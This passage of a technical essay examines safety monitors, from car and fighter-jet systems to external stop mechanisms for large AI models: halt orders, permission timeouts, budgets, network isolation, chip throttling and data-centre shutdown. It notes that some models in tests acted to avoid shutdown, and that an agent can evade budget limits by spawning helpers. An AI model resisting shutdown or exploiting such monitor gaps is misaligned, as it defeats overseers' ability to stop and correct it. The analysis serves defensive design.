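Skoglund and colleagues' own monitor does not meet the condition. The charge estimator can fail in the four ways they list as typical of sensors. Its output can go out of range, be off by a constant amount, oscillate, or get stuck at a believable value. A simple limit catches an estimate of 140%, but not one stuck at 60% while the battery charges. They therefore assign part of the work to the network, which needs its own tests under a newer standard for AI in road vehicles.

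One of those tests forced single bits of the network's inputs to 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimate, and faults in the temperature the smallest. The inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a range check would catch a bit stuck at 1 that turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6, but it would miss the same bit stuck at 0 when that turns 0.8 into 0.2. If the voltage sensor is faulty, the monitor receives the same wrong voltage as the network, which makes the sensor a common cause of failure.

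Skoglund and colleagues tested the network but left testing the monitor for future work. Their study is therefore useful for its condition and its list of failures, but it provides no evidence that the monitor would prevent a fire.

### Auto GCAS: a monitor for fighter pilots

The best operational record for this kind of monitor belongs to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards human pilots. It takes over an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and if that path is about to come within a buffer distance of the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

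In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force began fitting the automatic ground collision avoidance system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Air Combat Command counted four saves by mid-2016, when the software was on more than 600 aircraft. In a later post quoted by Defence Blog, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said the system had saved 10 pilots and 9 aircraft. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that the Air Force was still maintaining the system on F-16s in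 March 2026.

Before that, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real use, the true failure rate would very probably be below about 1 in 550. They are weaker evidence about dives in which the system should have acted and didn't, and a list of saves leaves out those dives too.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch the system off.

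The rule against nuisance trips came from a 1995 study. Test pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still just cleared the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts when less time than that remains, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. In a dive like the one in 2016, 1.5 seconds is about 1,350 feet.

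Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, override a recovery, or turn the system off.

Much of this would work as well with a network at the controls, because the recovery calculation doesn't depend on who or what is flying. But the task is unusually favourable to a monitor. Mountains don't move, a map shows where they are, and one manoeuvre is nearly always right, whereas a car's monitor has to detect pedestrians, who aren't on any map. Trained pilots also rarely dive at the ground by mistake, while a poor network might do so every few minutes and depend on the monitor each time.

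### Tempe: emergency braking switched off

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the computer was driving.

Volvo simulated the crash with the factory system on, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It tried 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour, compared with 39 in the actual crash.

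These results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also gives 43 miles per hour as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian, and the car was going slightly faster when the simulated braking began. Even so, some braking would clearly have been better than almost none.

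Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could disturb each other, and the Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Uber had earlier said the aim was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", an explanation the NTSB cited in its preliminary report (Fortune, 2018). Both explanations could be true, since radar interference could cause unnecessary braking. But a rule giving priority to the harder braking command would have been fairly simple to add, and different radar frequencies would have prevented the interference.

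Uber's own system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second by design, because Uber was worried about false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

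Uber relied on the human operator as the fallback. She was looking away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before the impact, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

Removing the one-second pause, which gets most of the attention, would not have helped much on its own. Uber's software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had braked immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. The late recognition mattered more. A monitor that used Uber's own list of detected objects would have been just as late, whereas the Volvo system had its own radar and camera.

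After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

### Missed hazards and false trips

Auto GCAS and Uber's software both waited before acting to avoid false alarms. Auto GCAS stops waiting just before recovery becomes impossible, but Uber's software started its one-second wait when the situation already required harder braking than it was allowed to use.

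Waiting to confirm a hazard always uses up distance. In the braking example, the monitor has to trip at 12.9 metres with a delay of 0.2 seconds. An extra second of confirmation would raise that to 28.8 metres. If the designer added that second without raising the threshold, the car would reach the wall before the brakes came on.

Raising the threshold also causes more false trips. Suppose the car often comes within 13.5 metres of an obstacle at 10 m/s before the network slows it down normally, and the distance readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. With the threshold at 12.9 metres, about 1 reading in 740 at that distance causes a false trip. If the designer adds half a metre to the threshold to allow for sensor errors, about 3 readings in 10 do.

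Requiring two low readings in a row makes things worse. If the readings come a tenth of a second apart, the delay grows to 0.3 seconds and the safe threshold rises to 14.3 metres, so the car trips the monitor on nearly every normal approach. A more accurate sensor would help, and so would a network that slows down earlier.

The right balance depends on what each error costs. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift door. A door that reopens for no reason wastes a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false trips to avoid closing on someone. In standard decision theory, if a false trip costs F and a missed hazard costs M, the monitor should trip whenever the probability of a real hazard is above

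F / (F + M)

If a missed collision is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the monitor should trip when the probability of a collision reaches about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all its trips would then be false, even though each was the right decision. People who see only the false trips will want to switch the monitor off. F should include that risk and the harm that a stop itself can do, for example to the driver behind.

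False alarms are a bigger problem when hazards are rare. A monitor that checks for danger ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the car stops unnecessarily about every three hours. If a real emergency occurs once every 1,000 hours, the car makes 360 unnecessary stops for each necessary one.

Training the network to keep away from the threshold, as Phan and colleagues did with their rover, reduces trips without weakening the monitor. This works well if the monitor covers every serious hazard, but a network penalized only when the monitor trips isn't trained to avoid the hazards the monitor misses, and training may even push it toward them. Designers who train a network this way should therefore judge it by actual collisions and near misses as well as by trips.

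## Separate hardware for the monitor in vehicles and robots

Even a monitor with a perfect threshold is useless if the fault that makes the network malfunction also stops the monitor. That risk depends on what the two share. The cheapest arrangement runs the monitor as another task on the network's processor, and the most expensive gives it its own chip, power supply and sensors. The table lists the arrangements from least to most separation.

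| Where the monitor runs | What it should survive | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A task on the same processor | A wrong command from the network | A processor fault, or a program that overwrites the monitor's memory or takes all its time |
| A separate partition on the same chip | A crash or break-in on the network's side | An error in the partitioning software, or a fault in the chip's clock or supply |
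| A safety processor on the same chip | A failure of the main processors, their clock or their supply | Overheating, damage to the chip, or a faulty start-up |
| A separate microcontroller | The loss of the whole AI chip | A fault in the board's power, or an error in its own program |
| A hard-wired relay | Any software fault | Welded contacts, or a machine that is dangerous without power |

At any of these steps the monitor may also share sensors with the network, which can matter more than where it runs.

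### Three levels of engine monitoring

Carmakers met this problem when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with electronics. Drenkhahn (2017), in *Sichere Software im Antriebsstrang*, a lecture for the parts maker Schaeffler, explains that a monitor normally has a different processor from the function it watches. The car industry adopted a cheaper variant called E-Gas, which Volkswagen, Audi, Daimler, BMW, Porsche and their suppliers first released in 2002. It has three levels:

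1. The function level reads the pedal and controls the engine.
2. The function-monitoring level, typically on the same processor, checks the function level's inputs and results and intervenes if they don't match.
3. The processor-monitoring level uses an independent module that sends the processor questions, checks the answers, and can shut off the engine's power without the processor's help.

Suppose the driver presses the pedal a fifth of the way down, and the monitoring software allows at most 60 newton-metres of torque for that position. If the software estimates that the engine is producing 150 newton-metres, it intervenes. It needs only an upper limit, so it can be much simpler than the engine control program. It can also read the pedal sensor directly. AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises software for cars, requires that E-Gas monitoring software have access to the raw sensor inputs.

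The independent module is necessary because a processor cannot reliably detect and report its own faults. AUTOSAR's self-test checks a processor's arithmetic and registers, but AUTOSAR warns that the test cannot reliably report the faults it finds, because the faulty processor has to produce the report. The test also misses temporary faults such as a flipped bit.

*EGAS Architecture Concept*, by the engineer nvdungx, includes a check of the monitoring software's program flow in the third level. If the right answer depends on the monitoring steps having run, the module detects when they stop. In Barr's account of the Toyota throttle, the watchdog's refreshes continued even if the task that ran several of the safety checks had died. Under this scheme, the answers should have stopped when that task died.

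nvdungx lists 17 guidelines for E-Gas, and some of them address problems that have also troubled other monitors. One is to test the shutoff path in every driving cycle, so that a broken one can't go unnoticed for years. Drenkhahn suggests deliberately tripping the external watchdog to do this. Another is to distinguish an "assumed" defect from a "confirmed" one and define a reaction to each. The car could limit its torque at once and shut off the engine only after confirmation, whereas Uber's software spent its second of confirmation doing almost nothing.

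The function and its monitoring software still share a processor, memory and a clock. A fault that corrupts both but leaves the answers correct would go undetected. Texas Instruments (2022) describes a somewhat more separate version for one of its chip families, in which the function and its monitoring run on different processing units on the chip, and a device outside the chip does the remaining monitoring.

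E-Gas would suit a learned engine controller well, because the pedal position determines how much torque is too much. A network that steers a car has no such reference, so its monitor has to be more complex. An engine is also easier to shut down safely. Drenkhahn points out that a driver whose engine stops can usually roll to the roadside and brake mechanically, but a driverless car needs a working controller to do the same.

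### Two operating systems on one chip

A hypervisor is a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system and share of memory and devices. Nesti and colleagues used one for their pendulum. The neural network ran under Linux on three of the chip's processor cores. The monitor and the fallback controller ran on a fourth core, under a small operating system designed for exact timing.

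Only the monitor's side could read the sensors and drive the motor. It sent the pendulum's position to the Linux side, which calculated a command and sent it back. If Linux crashed or an attacker took it over, the Linux side could send bad commands or none, but it could not drive the motor directly.

Late commands are a more ordinary danger. The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the whole exchange, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest command arrived only 24 microseconds before the deadline. At 250 commands a second, 10,000 commands amount to 40 seconds of running. Over a day, some would probably be late. The monitor's watchdog checks for late commands every 2 milliseconds and seems likely to be triggered in practice.

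Two partitions can also interfere without accessing each other's data. They share the connection to the memory chips, so a busy network could slow the monitor down. The hypervisor limits this by reserving memory bandwidth and part of the cache, the chip's small fast memory, for each partition.

The separation was weaker on the rover. Both sides ran Ubuntu Linux and ROS 2, a large collection of robot software, because these already supported the sensors and motors. The monitor's copy of Linux had no internet access and fewer services, but a bug in the code they shared could stop both sides. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because its code is so complex, whereas Ganssle recommends simplicity.

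Their experiments also provide little evidence of how well the hypervisor resists an attacker. The simulated attack changed the network's speed through a setting the researchers had built in for the purpose, and they concede that it might not count as a proper cyber-attack. It tested the monitor's speed limits, but nobody tried to break out of the Linux partition.

A hypervisor cannot protect the monitor from an overheated chip or a failing power supply. Nesti and colleagues accept this because some robots and drones lack the space or power for a second computer. This is reasonable for a ground robot that can stop safely, provided something outside the chip shuts off the motors when the chip fails.

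### Safety islands

A safety island is a group of processor cores on the same chip as the main processors, but with its own power supply and clock. NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes the one on Orin, an AI chip for vehicles and robots. This island has four pairs of cores, its own crystal, 3 megabytes of shared memory, and circuits that block interference from the rest of the chip. It receives error signals from all over the chip and can raise an alarm on a pin connected to an external microcontroller.

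Each pair of cores works in lockstep, meaning both run the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. The comparison detects a flipped bit in one core but not a programming error, because then both cores produce the same wrong result.

Orin's successor, Thor, also has an island. NVIDIA's June 2026 safety brief for the IGX Thor robotics platform rates the hardware using the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. For random hardware failures, the chip as a whole is compatible with level 2 and the island with level 3, which allows only a tenth as many dangerous failures. These ratings do not cover wrong outputs from a neural network running on working hardware.

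The island still depends on the main chip to start. Orin's island has no permanent memory, so the main chip's start-up software has to load the island's program every time. If that software is corrupt, the monitor may not start, or the wrong one may, and a separate crystal doesn't prevent this. NVIDIA also allows the island to start without its security keys, but warns that this is only for development. Developers have to remember to change this setting before the product ships, just as they have to remember to turn a disabled watchdog back on.

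Heat and physical damage affect the whole chip, so the beta factor is likely to be higher than for separate chips.

A designer can also undo the separation by giving the monitor's processor other work. Orin's island can run about 10 billion instructions a second, some 10,000 times as many as the original 8051, and NVIDIA offers this capacity for tasks that benefit from reliable hardware, such as vehicle control and combining sensor data. But if the island both steers the car and checks the steering, the monitor again shares a processor with the controller it checks.

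According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Function Safety*, the commercial Jetson AGX Orin modules do not have the functional-safety parts enabled. A robot builder who read only about the Orin chip could easily assume that they do.

### A separate microcontroller

If the AI chip burns out, the safety island on it fails too, so the IGX Thor platform has a separate safety microcontroller that watches for faults and triggers a response. Regular signals called heartbeats, much like watchdog refreshes, show that the parts are still running. The microcontroller is on the carrier board, not on the plug-in module that holds the Thor chip, so a company that buys the module and designs its own board has to add a safety microcontroller. NVIDIA's Thor development kit for cars also has one, made by Renesas.

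The microcontroller needs its own watchdog. In cars, nvdungx explains, its power supply chip usually provides one, along with a voltage monitor and a check on the processor's error signals. The power chip sends challenges to the microcontroller, and if the responses are late or wrong, it can reset the microcontroller or shut off the motor. Drenkhahn's version also has its own clock crystal.

Putting the power supply and the watchdog on one chip saves a part, but a single fault can then affect both the microcontroller and its monitor. If the chip fails and its output drops to zero, the microcontroller stops and a normally open relay turns the motor off. A rise in output is worse, because the excess voltage could damage the microcontroller while the circuit that should detect the fault is on the same failing chip. E-Gas therefore requires the shutoff path to keep working when a defective supply's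 output drifts.

openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, shows how much a separate microcontroller can do. A neural network drives, but its commands reach the car through a board called panda. According to *Welcome to panda*, the board contains an STM32 microcontroller, and its program has safety rules for each type of car. When it powers up, it sends nothing until the main computer selects a set of rules. The rules limit how abruptly the car can change course, and the driver can take over by pressing the brake.

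*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, on the company's blog, says that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". This makes openpilot a practical example of the main argument for monitors, since users can change the network freely as long as they don't change the panda's program or the driver monitoring.

This works because the panda only limits commands. It does not check them against the road, so a network that steers gently into oncoming traffic stays within those limits. According to the blog, doing nothing is always safe in this kind of system because the driver is responsible and can take over. That holds only if the driver is paying attention, and the driver in the Tempe crash was not.

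### Force limits and emergency stops in robots

Robot makers face the same choice with much larger models. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models turn camera images and spoken or written requests into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the July 2026 version can control a whole humanoid, from its feet to its fingers. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the November version as more dexterous, reliable and safe than its predecessor.

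Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommended separate low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force, so that the model does not have to guarantee physical safety by itself. The company's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) adds balance control and functional-safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. It leaves the design of those mechanisms to the robot's builder.

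A force limit suits simple hardware because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current. Suppose an elbow motor produces 2 newton-metres per amp after its gears, and the forearm is half a metre long. If the motor's drive circuit never supplies more than 25 amps, the torque cannot exceed 50 newton-metres and the hand can push with at most 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms. The model cannot raise this limit unless it can write to the drive's settings.

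But the current limit covers only a steady push. A moving arm also has momentum. If its effective mass is m, its speed v, and it stops over a distance d, the average force of the impact is

F = mv² / (2d)

If a moving mass of 4 kilograms hits something at 1 metre per second and stops within 1 centimetre, the force is 200 newtons, twice the limit for a steady push. The robot therefore needs a speed limit too. Halving the speed reduces the force to 50 newtons. The force limit also restricts what the arm can lift, and the speed limit makes the arm slower.

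An emergency stop can be even simpler. Pressing the button opens a relay that disconnects the motors without involving a processor, so software can't override it. However, the relay contacts can weld shut and keep the motors connected, a robot can fall when its motors lose power, and somebody has to be close enough to press the button.

Parada also describes a stop that depends on a learned model. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans the robot's tasks, can detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if someone comes too close. This could help a lot, because it may act before anyone reaches the button. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the same feature in an earlier model, warns that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

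Test results support that caution. *ARC* (2026) reports on ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests by Jindal, Kalashnikov and others at Google DeepMind. One part measures how well AI models stay within the limits of a particular robot body, such as its maximum force. All the leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had violation rates of at least 30%. Those models date from 2025, and Parada calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at following such constraints. But even a model that broke its force limit on only 1% of lifts would do so ten times a day in a robot that lifts 1,000 objects a day, while the current limit in the motor's drive would apply on every lift.

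Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together hard to get through. This works if the holes are in different places. A learned stop function and a learned motion controller that rely on the same cameras probably share some weaknesses, for example when the sun shines straight into the lens.

### Shared sensors

A monitor that gets its list of obstacles from the network will miss every obstacle the network misses, even if it runs on a separate chip with its own battery. Suppose a network gives 100 dangerous commands, 60 because it missed an obstacle and 40 because it steered badly around one it had detected. A monitor that uses the network's list can catch at most the 40. A monitor with its own sensor that independently misses one obstacle in ten would let through about 6 of the other 60.

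Nesti and colleagues' rover is an intermediate case. The monitor's side reads the lidar itself and reduces up to 300,000 points to three distances, straight ahead and at 45 degrees on each side. It uses these distances and sends them to the network. The network therefore can't corrupt the monitor's data, and the monitor can stop the rover if the network steers it toward a wall. But the camera only detects a printed code at the end of the course, so neither the monitor nor the network can detect what the lidar misses, such as a glass door. The processing also discards every point above half a metre, the rover's height, so a mistake in that setting could make both miss a low shelf.

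*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate computers remain vulnerable to design faults that their learned components share. Two identical networks on separate chips, for example, would misjudge an unfamiliar object in the same way. The paper recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead. It also proposes more cooperation between the learned and the safety-related perception. That might avoid some unnecessary interventions by the monitor, but any information the monitor accepts from the network can carry the network's errors.

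A well-known way to check a single measurement is to use duplicate sensors with different response curves, separate wiring and separate supplies, as nvdungx recommends. For example, one pedal sensor might give twice the voltage of the other. If a short circuit joined their wires, the voltages would be equal and the check would detect the fault, whereas identical sensors would appear to agree.

Comparing a camera with a lidar is hard, because software first has to decide which points and pixels belong to the same object. A monitor can avoid most of that work by using its own lidar or radar to check only whether anything solid is within the stopping distance, without identifying it. Such a monitor would not have needed to classify Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle before braking. It would also brake for an empty cardboard box, which is usually acceptable for a slow robot in a warehouse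 but less so for a car on a motorway.

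## Stopping large AI models from outside

A monitor can check whether a robot's path is clear, but a large language model acts by producing text, code and commands, which have no position or speed to measure. People can still stop the model from outside, because it runs on chips in a data centre and produces nothing once those chips stop running it.

A command stop triggers when somebody orders it. A default stop triggers when an expected approval or heartbeat doesn't arrive. A fixed limit triggers when time, computation, spending or network use reaches a preset amount. Only the default stop is a watchdog in the strict sense, because a watchdog triggers when an expected signal is missing.

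| Mechanism | What causes the stop | If the people in charge do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command stop | An order | The model keeps running | An operator halts a job |
| Default stop | A missing approval or heartbeat | The model stops | Nobody renews a chip's licence |
| Fixed limit | A count reaches its maximum | The model runs up to the limit | An agent has spent its $50 |

### A halt order within 35 seconds

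In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a command stop for the company's own research, a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not, so the stop works without the model's cooperation.

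Thirty-five seconds is about 2,000 times the timeout of the AT89S52's watchdog. In that time, a job running 10,000 copies of a model, each producing 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, could produce another 35 million tokens before it stopped. The extra output hardly matters if the copies are working on practice problems in a sealed environment, but it matters a lot if they can reach other computers.

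Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than stopping it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaced something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. On that timetable, a job could run for an hour before anyone ordered a halt, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. 凤凰网 reports that by November the monitoring system could also pause a job directly, without waiting for staff, if the risk was high enough.

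OpenAI has used command stops on a large scale. After a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, it paused its most advanced models in every research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one before letting them resume, as with a latched trip. Many jobs were still waiting in August, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays". A research laboratory can tolerate this disruption, but a hospital that relied on the same model might not be able to, so its command stop would need a fallback, such as an older model or a paper procedure.

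Lawmakers have mostly asked for command stops too. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers of powerful systems to be able to shut them down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Both measures depend on someone noticing the problem and on the order reaching the system.

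### Stops that need no order

The software that runs the models also stops by default. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is back. The 35-second delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which saves the software from checking each request with Control Room. Each permission therefore works much like a watchdog refresh that lasts at most 35 seconds.

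The permission comes from Control Room, whereas a watchdog's refresh comes from the part being watched. It shows only that Control Room is running and that nobody has ordered a halt. It carries no information about what the model is writing, and neither would a heartbeat from the model.

The lifetime of a permission involves the same compromise as a watchdog's timeout. With 35-second permissions, a one-minute outage stops every job. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate, which would make jobs sensitive to even shorter outages unless the approval service had a reliable backup. At the other extreme, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* cites proposals for licences in a chip's firmware. If the chip needed a new licence every week, a one-day outage would do no harm, but the chip could keep running for up to a week after the authorities refused to renew its licence.

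OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is nearly a default stop, because staff are expected to pause the job unless they can show conclusively that the alert is false. But people have to carry out the pause, so the job continues if the message never reaches them. OpenAI could close this gap by having each serious alert start a 30-minute countdown in Control Room that would halt the job unless someone cleared the alert in time. The clearance would then be a true watchdog refresh, and it would be better evidence than most refreshes because a person would have looked at the case first.

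An approval can also cover a whole training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, in which the model is trained by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments for safety like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration.

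If training halts whenever the document is missing, the trigger is as clear as a watchdog's. The document's value as evidence depends on how people write and review it. An approval that a manager signs every Friday without reading is like a watchdog refresh sent from a timer interrupt, which keeps arriving after the main program has hung.

### Limits on time, money and network access

A fixed limit can stop an AI model without anyone's order or approval. For example, a company might give an AI agent two hours, five million tokens and $50 to plan a conference. Ordinary software can track all three, and the agent cannot extend these limits by behaving well, just as a guest program cannot extend its time on Stajano and Anderson's Grenade Timer.

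The counter has to be outside the agent's reach. A prepaid card works well for limiting spending, because the bank declines any purchase above the balance, whatever the agent has recorded in its own accounts. The limit must also cover everything the agent starts. If an agent with a $50 limit can start ten helpers with $50 each, the real limit is $550.

Limits on single actions don't prevent many permitted actions from adding up to harm, as NEAR's thousands of short thruster firings showed. OpenAI had a comparable problem with a model trained to work on long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. OpenAI says that blocking or approving individual actions is no longer enough when a model works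 alone for hours, days or weeks. A total budget is a cruder solution. It limits whatever it counts over the whole sequence, but it doesn't stop a short harmful sequence that uses little of the budget.

Network access is probably the best quantity to limit, because the limit can be zero. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sealed environments for models that are still in research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the same policy, adds that models are trained without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is close to how a brown-out detector works, since nobody has to judge whether a message to the outside is harmful when there should be no messages.

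Because a single barrier can fail, OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or one supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. Barriers can still fail together if they share a flaw, such as two firewalls with the same faulty software.

### Slowing the chip down

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a July 2026 paper by Princeton researchers, proposes mechanisms that would let a chip slow a model down without stopping it. The researchers simulated Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre chip, and reduced its memory system's resources one at a time.

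A language model processes the whole prompt at once (prefill) and then produces the answer token by token (decode). Prefill reuses a lot of data from the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share, so shrinking the cache slows it down. Decode spends much of its time waiting for data, so it slows down when each request to the cache takes longer. The table gives the loss of speed when the chip has one eighth of the normal resource, or eight times the normal delay.

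| What the chip restricts | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Rate at which the L2 cache responds | 66% | 19% |
| Access to each core's own shared memory | 63% | 17% |
| Delay of the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |

A phase that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long. Suppose a request normally needs one second of prefill and nine of decode. The longer cache delay mainly slows decode, so the request takes about 46 seconds instead of 10. The smaller cache mainly slows prefill, so the same request takes about 14 seconds. A throttle that has to work on every kind of request therefore needs at least two of these restrictions.

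Each mechanism adds at most about 10,700 one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a chip of this size. A new setting takes effect within one clock cycle, but in prefill, speed takes 5,000 to 80,000 cycles to settle at its new level. The paper converts 80,000 cycles at 1,410 MHz into about 50 milliseconds, which seems to be an error because the correct figure is 57 microseconds, though either delay would be short enough.

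The restrictions also slowed the language model far more than most of the six other programs, including scientific and graphics software, that were run on the simulated chip. Switching off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. A data centre could therefore throttle a suspect model while other customers' work on the same chips continued.

A throttle slows a model's output but does not change its content. Dangerous instructions that would have taken ten seconds to write are still complete after 50. The paper argues that a slowed system must either take longer or switch to a weaker model. This is true for a fixed number of chips, but an operator with five times as many could restore most of the total output. The results come from simulation, and nobody has yet built the mechanism into a chip.

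Throttling seems most useful while people are still deciding whether to halt a job. A data centre could throttle the job at the first alert and halt it once the alert is confirmed, similar to E-Gas's two-step response to engine faults. If the throttle cut decode speed by 80%, the job in the earlier example would produce 7 million tokens instead of 35 million while the halt order took effect. Throttling a job on a false alarm would also be less disruptive than halting it, so the operator could act on weaker evidence.

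The paper doesn't settle what should trigger the throttle, but it suggests either a detector on the chip or a cryptographically signed message from a trusted authority. The detector needs a way to measure danger, while the signed message makes the throttle a milder form of command stop.

### Halting a whole data centre

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need to stop many AI models at once and rates how ready each technique is. It rates the readiness of data-centre controls, such as kill switches for chips and limits on connections between chips, as high, meaning that no technological hurdles remain. It rates mechanisms built into the chips as low, meaning that they lack even working prototypes. Software controls also rate low and may be easier to get round. The ratings are the researchers' own preliminary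 estimates.

A government can only switch off a data centre it knows about. Barnett and colleagues therefore include tracking of chip shipments (high), regular inspections (high) and moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centres (medium). They want international tracking to start soon, because chips that are already scattered are harder to find. A default stop would have an advantage over a command here, because a chip that needs a fresh licence to keep running will stop even if the authorities have lost track of it, whereas they can only send a halt order to a location they know.

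Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward while a system is confined to data centres. They doubt that anyone could stop one that had spread to ordinary computers around the world. The last resorts they suggest for study include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Neither would produce a safe state, since hospitals and water pumps also need electricity. Stopping a system from outside therefore depends on containing it beforehand by limiting its network access.

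Stopping the chips also does not undo what an agent has already done, and a half-changed database may be worse than either the old version or the new one.

### Training a model to accept shutdown

None of these stops needs the model's cooperation. A developer could also train the model to accept a shutdown order and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

These rules would apply to the model itself, so they would work only as well as its training. Clementine's software timeout similarly depended on the system it was meant to guard. In tests, some models have acted to avoid shutdown, so a stop that needs the model's cooperation may fail when people need it.

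Such training could still be very useful alongside an outside stop. A model that accepts an order to stop can finish a database change, save its notes and report where it got to, much as a robot making a controlled stop sits down before its motors lose power. The outside stop should follow after a fixed delay, whether or not the model has finished. Engineers would need to test the outside stop with the model's cooperation switched off, because a fault in it could go unnoticed for years if the model always shut down when ordered.

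### No voltage for harm

All these stops are simple to carry out, but triggering them at the right time is difficult. A brown-out detector compares one voltage with one threshold, and a lower voltage is always worse, but there is no such scale for text. A command that deletes temporary files may differ by one word from a command that deletes a company's only backup. The same list of lethal doses is useful to a pharmacist and to a poisoner, so even a perfect measurement of the output would not be enough to determine whether it is harmful.

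Simple rules catch some cases. Software can block known malicious addresses or refuse any command that touches the backup folder. But a person can phrase the same dangerous request in thousands of ways, and nobody can list them all. People can't read everything either. If a company's models produced 100 billion tokens a day, reading them at a normal speed would take more than 600,000 people working eight hours each.

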